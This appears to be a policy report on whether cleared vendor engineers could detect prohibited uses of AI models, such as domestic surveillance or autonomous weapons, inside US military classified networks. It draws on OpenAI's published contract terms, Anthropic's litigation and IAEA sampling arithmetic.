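# Vendor engineers as monitors of AI use inside classified customers

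## The arrangement and the uses it is meant to catch

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are AI systems that read and write text and can carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that build them sell them to the United States military, which in 2026 cleared models from a growing number of suppliers for use on its classified networks. Some of these companies forbid certain uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and control of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Such bans are hard to enforce inside an organisation that keeps outsiders away from its work. Some companies try to address this by sending in their own engineers, who hold security clearances, work beside the customer's staff and can, in principle, see how the customer uses the product.

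Vendor engineers, known in the industry as forward-deployed engineers, become embedded monitors when they also have the task of noticing prohibited uses and helping to stop them. OpenAI made the case for such monitors in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post about its contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company listed cleared staff "in the loop" among its protections, along with the contract, delivery through the cloud and its safety stack. A safety stack is the technical safeguards around a model: refusals that the company trains into it, checks on use, and classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag or block certain kinds of requests. OpenAI wrote that the engineers will be "helping the government", with cleared safety researchers in the loop, but did not explain there what being in the loop involves.

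### Classified networks and the engineers who work on them

The US government classifies its secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage a leak would do. It keeps them on classified networks, which have their own computers, cables and data centres. Many of these networks have an air gap, meaning they have no connection to the internet, and cloud services for such work run in data centres behind the same gap. Somebody has to move files through a controlled point to bring in a new model or take out a record of what users typed, and anything leaving needs a security review. An AI company can read usage records for its public service from its own offices, but it can't count on doing so for a classified one.

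A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it may trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still gets only the secrets that the task at hand requires, so an engineer who repairs a model for a supply office has no claim to read what the targeting staff ask it. A compartment is a body of classified work with stricter limits. It has its own list of admitted people and is closed to everyone else, whatever their clearance. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.01* (2016), an instruction on protecting secrets, forbids officials to classify information in order to "conceal violations of law", but this rule does not give an engineer the right to see classified work.

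The engineer mostly does support work, which includes installing the model, connecting it to the customer's databases, adapting it to a particular unit's jargon and file formats, and teaching people to use it. The engineer also finds out why answers come back slowly, a search misses half the documents, or the model refuses a request that the user thinks is routine. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) describes this kind of practical help at a NATO exercise that November, where the alliance's operators built and deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, with OpenAI's assistance.

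*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes the same kind of work, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a lawsuit. Under agreements from July 2025, four AI companies promised the Pentagon briefings, training seminars, forecasts of the risks in their own products and "tabletop exercises", in which engineers and policy experts play through a scenario with officials. A later amendment to OpenAI's agreement, for classified networks, adds engineers who work inside the military to help its staff use the system.

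### How the companies came onto classified networks

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced those first agreements on 14 July 2025 (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes. Claude also reached classified networks as part of Maven, a set of military tools from the software company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

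In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that set the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that standard, also known as "all lawful uses", the government may use the AI for anything the law permits. A seller that wants to forbid a lawful use has to negotiate an exception.

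Anthropic refused to extend its work to classified networks under a new contract without written bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which led to lawsuits. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, published some of the wording the next day, and announced additions on 2 March.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. Oracle joined within hours, and the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now names all eight. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still settling details that day. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of the Pentagon's security grades for computer networks. Level 6 is for secret data, but press accounts conflict on Level 7.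 Breaking Defense described it as a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems, while *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) put the ceiling of both levels at secret. If Breaking Defense is right, the models can be used for the kind of work most often held in compartments.

The Pentagon handles its unclassified work separately. It did not add ChatGPT to the tools approved for that work until 31 August (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

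### What OpenAI's contract rules out

OpenAI published several clauses of its contract, so most of the public argument about prohibited uses concerns that one document. The company names three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract wording is more qualified. It starts from permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and then sets limits:

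- The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control.
- It may not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require a person's approval.
- It may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", a ban that the contract ties to existing authorities. These include the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA; and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work.
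- It may not do domestic police work, except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws allow.
- Under the March additions, it "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon accepts that this excludes "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercial personal data.

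OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

OpenAI reads these terms as ruling out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company wrote that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract explicitly excludes it from lawful use. A fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge device", a computer in or near the weapon, and OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud. The company also says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes to them would not loosen the limits.

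Critics have also questioned the wording of the same clauses, starting with "unconstrained". Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, written before the March additions, argued that any constraint at all might take a monitoring program outside the ban, and that officials who believe they may buy data without a warrant might not count it as "private information". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, conceded part of this to Transformer: "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets". But she said the contract still prohibited mass domestic surveillance. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, accepted that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered" and said the new wording dealt with them.

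The new wording added "intentionally" and "deliberate". Both words have a history in intelligence law, where agencies distinguish Americans they target from Americans whose data they collect along with a foreign target's. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one in a hundred were American, the military would hold the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without having tracked any of them "deliberately".

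"Surveillance" is also a legal term of art. Laperruque pointed out that the government has long applied it to gathering data and not to later searches of data it already holds. Pentagon rules make a similar distinction. According to an account published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, information counts as "collected" when a defence intelligence unit receives it. If surveillance happens on receipt, an AI model that sorts the files a year later may not be conducting surveillance. But the March text covers the "use" of commercial data as well as its purchase, so this narrow reading is hard to sustain for bought records. The word "deliberate" is the more serious weakness, because it depends on what someone intended.

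Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of that blog, argued that cloud delivery does not prevent an AI from controlling weapons, because an AI in a distant data centre could steer a drone just as a human pilot does from a ground station. The weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

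OpenAI's answer about future changes in the law has drawn the most detailed rebuttal. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argued that "lawful" means lawful on the day of use. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings banks had contracts that required compliance with "all applicable statutes". The Supreme Court held that this included later statutes. Parties who want their contract to stay under the law as it stood at signing write a special "freezing clause". OpenAI has published none, although most of the contract remains secret and could contain one. On the published text, Howard and Versweyveld have the stronger argument. If they are right, an embedded monitor would have to apply a standard that courts, Congress and the Pentagon can all change while the engineer is at work.

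### An example: sorting phone-location records

Suppose an analyst on a classified network opens a table with several million rows. Each row holds a code for one phone, a time and coordinates. A data broker assembled the records from ordinary phone apps and sold them. The analyst asks the model to work out where each phone spends the night, to group phones that travel together, and to list every phone that stopped at any of forty addresses. A vendor engineer, there to repair a slow database connection, reads the request over the analyst's shoulder.

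Requests like this are plausible. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, told a senator in January 2021 that it bought such data, and Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) described the procedure. The records arrived with American and foreign phones mixed together. The agency moved the American ones into a separate database, which analysts could search only with permission from its leadership, its lawyers and its oversight office. It had granted that permission five times in two and a half years. According to New York Times reporting that Transformer quoted, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic also broke down over this kind of commercial data, because the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk location and browsing data on Americans and Anthropic wanted a binding promise that it would not use Claude to do so. AI raises the stakes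 because it can get through records that an agency could always buy but could not pay enough people to read.

If all forty addresses are in Ohio, the engineer has good reason to ask questions, but the coordinates leave out most of the facts that decide whether the use is allowed. The clause protects "U.S. persons and nationals", a legal status that coordinates don't show, so a phone in Amman may belong to an American and a phone in Ohio to a foreign visitor. The analyst's purpose also matters, because the same query can serve a hunt for a foreign spy ring or a list of people who went to a protest. So does the analyst's employer. An intelligence agency needs a separate agreement to use OpenAI's system, but its officers sit on joint task forces with other units, and Laperruque asked what would stop them from having a colleague run the request. A lawyer may or may not have a signed approval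 on file. The legal opinion behind the purchase may also be secret, and Laperruque noted that the executive branch has never published its reasoning on how such purchases fit the Fourth Amendment.

Laperruque also raised a middle case, in which the military uses the model to trace the movements of phones across stretches of the southern border that the government has designated "National Defense Areas". The phones are on American soil, and many of their owners are surely American. The Pentagon could describe the work as protecting a military zone, with Americans caught up in it incidentally, while OpenAI could describe it as deliberate tracking with commercial data. The engineer could not tell from the screen which description was correct.

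The law on this type of record also changed within four months of the contract. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people have "a reasonable expectation of privacy" in records of their phone's location, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explained that *Carpenter* (2018) had covered days or months of tracking, while *Chatrie* concerned a few hours. But the police in *Chatrie* had demanded the records from Google, and government lawyers can still argue that buying data is different. The DIA took that position in 2021, when it said it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for data it buys, as CyberScoop reported. Also in June, a warrantless surveillance program lapsed, and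 Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) described an effort in Congress to revive it through the annual defence bill. An engineer who learned the rules in March would have needed a new briefing by July, and possibly another by the end of the year.

### The five steps, and whose job they are

Any monitor, whether a vendor engineer or an official inspector, has to complete five steps before a prohibited use stops:

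1. Gain access. The monitor must be able to see the activity at all. Need-to-know and compartments determine how much of the customer's AI use falls within view, a share known as coverage.
2. Notice. Out of everything within view, the monitor must look at the right item. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, staff entered tens of millions of prompts in five months.
3. Recognise. The monitor must identify the item as prohibited. The chance of doing so, given that the monitor sees it, is the recognition rate, and the location records show how low it could be for an honest and attentive person.
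4. Report. The monitor must tell someone who has both the authority to act and the clearance to hear the details.
5. Get the use stopped in time. A model can sort a table of phone records in an afternoon. The remedy that OpenAI names for a breach is to terminate the contract.

The steps form a chain, so a failure at any one of them lets the use go ahead.

These steps are an inspector's job. A nuclear inspector, for example, works for a regulator or an international agency, has a legal right to enter, and succeeds when a violation is found. A vendor engineer is invited in by the customer to make a product work, and succeeds when people use it more. Hegseth's January memorandum strengthens that incentive by making future funding for AI projects depend mainly on measures of usage and effect on the mission. An engineer who slows a project down to ask about its legal basis worsens the measures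 the customer uses to judge the employer's product.

Refusals put the two jobs in conflict. When a model declines a request, its safeguards may be working as the company intended, but the user sees a fault and calls the engineer to fix it. The Pentagon has shown an interest in fewer refusals. A contract document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes models with "minimal refusal rates", although OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase.

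One advantage of using support work for monitoring is that people who want help show engineers their actual tasks, including the odd ones that go wrong, which they might hide from an inspector. Transformer, though critical of the deal, acknowledged that having engineers on site arguably gives OpenAI a better view of how the government uses its models than Anthropic would have had. A national security lawyer consulted by Astral Codex Ten was "very skeptical" that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI's staff meaningfully in the loop on sensitive work.

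## What contracts and court records say vendor engineers can see and do

Two sets of records give some idea of what being "in the loop" involves: contract papers that the Pentagon released because of a lawsuit, and sworn statements from Anthropic's court cases over its designation as a supply-chain risk. They describe different ways of running a model on a classified network. What a vendor engineer can see depends heavily on who runs the computers and much less on the engineer's clearance.

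### OpenAI's promises and the released contract papers

Software does most of the checking, and by OpenAI's own account its embedded staff are a backup. The engineers give practical support, while the safety researchers, who study whether models behave as intended, will "help improve systems over time". OpenAI wrote that its set-up lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly through classifiers that it runs and updates itself. When the company explained why its models could not end up powering autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, it relied on the safety stack, the contract and existing law, and then mentioned its personnel "for additional assurance".

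The contract amendment of 27 February 2026, which The Intercept obtained, lets OpenAI send its support engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, service components and theatre components. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs military operations of one kind or in one region, such as Central Command in the Middle East. An OpenAI engineer could work in the same building as officers who plan strikes. But nothing The Intercept reported from the readable text gives the engineer a duty to look for prohibited uses, a right to read usage records, or a person to report to.

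OpenAI's agreement for classified networks may contain such terms in a section headed "System Oversight", but the Pentagon blacked out the whole section. The heading could mean, for example, that OpenAI checks how the military uses the model, or that the military checks how well the model works. The papers released for Google and xAI have no section with that name. This is weak evidence that those companies lack oversight rights, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements for classified networks.

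The July 2025 agreements also let all four companies receive sensitive information, including test data built around military tasks and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". An engineer who learned from these briefings what a unit does could better understand why it wants a table of phone records sorted. But the briefings are meant to help the companies develop products, and the Pentagon decides which ones are appropriate. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the contracts show engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance and targeting. If she is right, the engineers would be monitoring the use of systems they had helped build.

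### The disputed clause on refusals

Support calls that follow a refusal can be useful to a monitor, because an engineer may see a request that would otherwise never have reached them. A model that almost never refuses leads to fewer of these calls.

This is one reason to care about a contract document labelled "P00003", which the Pentagon also released to The Intercept. Among the things OpenAI would deliver, it listed testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". In a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003.

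OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the department had agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version". A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was labeled a draft.

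A mix-up between drafts is believable, and both parties now give the same account, but neither had given The Intercept the correct version by the time it published. The February amendment for classified networks also has a section on testing and refining Mission Models, which the Pentagon blacked out. By OpenAI's account, though, the department proposed the phrase, so it did at one point ask for a model that seldom refuses. OpenAI says it is still unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

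### Anthropic's sworn evidence

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. When Anthropic sued over its designation, it had to explain under oath what it could do to a model after handing it over. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, gave the main technical statements. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had not disputed their account:

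- Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to its main contractor, and has no further role in deploying it.
- Anthropic cannot see what military users type.
- Anthropic cannot change a model that is in use or shut it down. To alter Claude's behaviour it must train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before the department approves it.
- Claude Gov includes a safeguard that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything.
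- The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare are purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

Anthropic had an interest in appearing harmless, since the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the government controls those systems, had reason to contradict Anthropic's statements and produced no evidence against them. The government also retreated from its own claims. On 17 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted this claim. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

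Anthropic could not view any prompts through its own technology, even though it held a top-secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. The Pentagon's security agency had granted the clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

This evidence is consistent with a modest version of the claim that Anthropic's engineers could monitor military queries. The sworn statements cover what the company can reach through its technology, but not what a cleared employee might see on a user's screen during a support visit. The risk scores also exist somewhere in the customer's or contractor's system, so the host could choose to show them to an engineer. In both cases, the engineer would need the host's invitation.

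Confusing two products could also explain the claim. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov does not have these safeguards, but someone who knew only the commercial service could easily assume it did.

### How hosting determines what an engineer can see

A prompt travels from the user's computer to a server that runs the model. Whoever administers that server can record the prompt, pass it through a classifier, hold back the answer or install a different model. In a vendor-run cloud, the AI company administers the server. In a third party's isolated system, the AI company hands over the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a contractor or agency administers the server. A visiting engineer has only the access that the host provides.

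| | Vendor-run cloud, as OpenAI describes it | Third-party system, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | OpenAI says it can verify independently that its red lines hold, but has not said who reads the records | Anthropic cannot see prompts |
| Classifiers | OpenAI runs and updates them | A limited safeguard records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read |
| Changing safeguards | OpenAI says it has full control of the safety stack | Anthropic must supply a new model, which the department tests and approves |
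| Stopping a use | Refusals, and classifiers if they can block requests | Refusals that Anthropic trained into the model before delivery |
| Evidence | A company post about a mostly secret contract | Sworn statements that the government did not rebut |

OpenAI's claims are more promising for monitoring, but the evidence for Anthropic's account is much stronger. On a classified network, a classifier's alert may contain classified information, so someone with the right clearance would have to read it instead of OpenAI's ordinary safety team. Reading such alerts would be a useful job for the cleared safety researchers and is one plausible meaning of "in the loop", but OpenAI has not said that they do it.

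A classifier that checked every prompt would also cover far more use than an engineer who visits a few offices. It would still struggle with requests like the phone-location search, where the text alone is not enough to tell whether the use is allowed.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's classifiers can block a request or only flag it. Tillipman (2026) argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government accepted OpenAI's arrangement because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling a model mid-operation. This is hard to reconcile with a safety stack that OpenAI controls and updates, because classifiers that can block requests would let OpenAI interrupt an operation. If the classifiers can only flag requests, a person has to see the flag and persuade someone to act on it.

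Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, raised a related problem in the contract. The safety stack might block something that the "any lawful use" standard permits, and the published terms do not settle which provision would take precedence. OpenAI says that it retains "full discretion" over the stack. In his January memorandum, however, Hegseth favours models without vendor usage restrictions, and Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since proposed a similar clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse work because of a contractor's "discretionary policies".

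### Two rulings on a vendor's influence

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two different laws, which led to two cases with opposite results. The California case concerned a law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. A technology vendor, Lin wrote, does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions" or holds out for particular terms. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

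The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly, covering sabotage or other manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the department had acted on the company's refusal to accept a contract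 term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision when the court heard the case in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. At the same hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, the third member of the panel, called the model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted.

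The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. Lin's findings concern access to a model after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit majority was worried about a vendor's influence before delivery, through training. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary that summarises Ramasamy's statement, reports that Anthropic gave a Claude model extra training to suit classified work. A company can influence what a model will refuse without being able to see what people ask it. It then has some power to prevent prohibited uses but very little to detect them.

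The judges disagreed about what Claude's refusals and Anthropic's questions prove. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The government also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that Anthropic had not acted to stop that use, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company did not object. The D.C. Circuit majority treated refusals and a dispute over a military operation as support for excluding the company.

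If a company asks its engineers to act as monitors, an engineer who questions a use during an operation could give the Pentagon grounds to treat the company as unreliable. The 2018 law also lists the risk that someone may "extract data". Taking usage records off a classified network to show colleagues might count as that, unless the contract allowed it, and would probably also break secrecy rules.

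The D.C. Circuit's decision may not be final, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

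### The government's objection to vendor oversight

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael's memorandum recommending the designation similarly complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders had said that the department would need to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Still, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier before making an urgent decision.

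The objection is partly about authority, since military officers answer through a chain of command to an elected president, while a vendor's engineers answer to a company. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The objection is also about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a system the military depends on. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. case.

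Some critics of military AI share the concern about authority. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over wartime decisions "that are ultimately state obligations". Amodei has also said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement is over whether refusing to supply a product for certain uses amounts to making those decisions.

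The government's argument is stronger against an embedded monitor with the power to intervene than against a written ban. A monitor who stops a task under way has taken part in the operation. Under a ban, the customer knows in advance what it cannot have and can buy elsewhere. The argument is also weaker against a monitor who only reports afterwards than against one who can intervene. It applies better to a military strike than to domestic surveillance, because a search of Americans' records can usually wait for a lawyer.

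Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have accepted much of the government's position. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees at a staff meeting in early March, according to Tillipman. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. An engineer could follow this instruction and still report that analysts were tracking Americans, because that is a question about the contract. The instruction is harder to follow when monitoring weapons. To judge whether a model is "independently" directing a weapon, an engineer has to know how much the officers in charge rely on the model's answers, and asking them comes close to questioning the operation.

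### What a company can do about a breach

OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, as with any other contract, and added, "We don't expect that to happen."

Tillipman explained why this remedy may be of little use. Under an ordinary federal contract, the government can order changes or end the deal at its own convenience. A contractor that disagrees usually has to keep working and seek compensation later, through a disputes process that may take months or years. By then the military has finished the surveillance or carried out the strike, and the usual remedy, a payment to the vendor, does nothing for the people affected.

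The AI agreements may not provide even that process. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of deal that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. The standard disputes law does not cover these agreements, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not said what type of agreement it signed. When a model reaches the military inside another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir, the rights are spread over several contracts, and the AI company's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model. An engineer who noticed a breach might then first have to find out whose contract it violated.

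Termination also withdraws the model from every user, including those who do nothing wrong, and it comes after the conduct that prompted it. It may not even be possible. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

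The court record supports this concern. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Three days later, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Anthropic was not trying to leave abruptly, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The episode therefore shows what pressure the government was prepared to threaten, but not what would happen if a vendor withdrew over a breach.

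A company that withdrew might not stop the use either. Altman told staff that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

OpenAI's main reply is that its protections should work before a breach occurs. It argues that its layered safeguards make its red lines easier to enforce than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's. It also expects to raise concerns in a working group that the Pentagon plans to set up with AI companies and cloud providers. Tillipman saw some merit in the technical part of this reply, writing that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available on paper, since it might prevent a use for which a contract could only provide a penalty.

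Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" in an internal memo, which he wrote hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic and which The Information later published. He was describing a rival that had just won the business Anthropic lost, so the remark carries limited weight. But Altman also made the protection sound fragile when he told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

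## How much a monitor could detect in theory

Even a monitor with full access to a customer's usage records couldn't read them all. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with stores that hold thousands of containers, so they check a random sample. The arithmetic of random sampling gives a rough idea of how many hours an embedded monitor would need and which difficulties extra hours would not fix.

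### The sampling formula

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, work known as safeguards. Its inspectors compare an operator's records with what is actually in the containers. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives a formula for how many items to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

- N is the number of items in the group, such as the containers in one store.
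- D is the number of "defects": the fewest containers that somebody would have to empty to obtain a given amount of material.
- β is the chance of missing every defect that the inspector is willing to accept, so 1 − β is the detection probability.
- n is the number of items to check, rounded up.

An inspector who checks a random share n/N of the items has about a 1 − n/N chance of missing a given defect, and about a (1 − n/N)^D chance of missing all D defects. Setting the second figure equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The formula is approximate, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

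The formula also assumes that an inspector who checks a defective item will recognise the defect. The IAEA treats the probability of recognition separately, and warns that it may bring actual detection below the target. For an embedded monitor, this probability is the recognition rate.

### Setting detection goals in advance

Somebody has to choose D and β before the inspection starts. The Agency bases D on a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If each container in a store holds 2 kilograms of plutonium, a thief needs four containers to get a significant quantity, so D is 4.

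The IAEA also considers how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA set matching detection goals: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs more processing. It allowed more time for states that it had concluded had no undeclared nuclear activities. The IAEA now adapts its targets to each state.

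Common detection levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. Even the Agency, then, sometimes plans for a sample that will probably miss a diversion.

OpenAI's published clauses contain no comparable figures. A goal of this kind might be a 90% chance of finding, within a month, any project that tracks more than 1,000 people in the United States. The company would then have to estimate D, the number of sessions such a project needs. Timely detection is harder than in nuclear work because a prohibited search may take only an afternoon. A monthly review could catch a continuing project but would come too late to prevent a single search.

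### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a classified customer runs 100,000 AI sessions a month and a monitor takes five minutes to read each one. The monitor wants a 90% chance of seeing at least one prohibited session.

| Prohibited sessions in the month | Sessions to read | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 4,500 | 375 |
| 10 | About 20,600 | 1,714 |
| 5 | About 36,900 | 3,075 |
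| 1 | 90,000 | 7,500 |

If there were 50 prohibited sessions, detecting the misuse by random reading would take two or three people working full time, which a large AI company could afford. Detecting a single improper search would take nearly fifty people. Random reading is therefore a reasonable way to find a sustained surveillance programme but a very poor way to find an isolated abuse.

A monitor who accepts a lower chance of detection needs much less time. If there are 50 prohibited sessions, a 50% chance of seeing at least one takes about 115 hours of reading, and a 20% chance takes 37. Faster detection requires more reading. If the prohibited sessions are spread evenly over the month, a monitor who wants a 90% chance of seeing one within any given week has to read more than 4,000 sessions every week.

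If the monitor recognises only half of the prohibited sessions they read, they need to read about 9,000 sessions instead of 4,500, which takes 750 hours.

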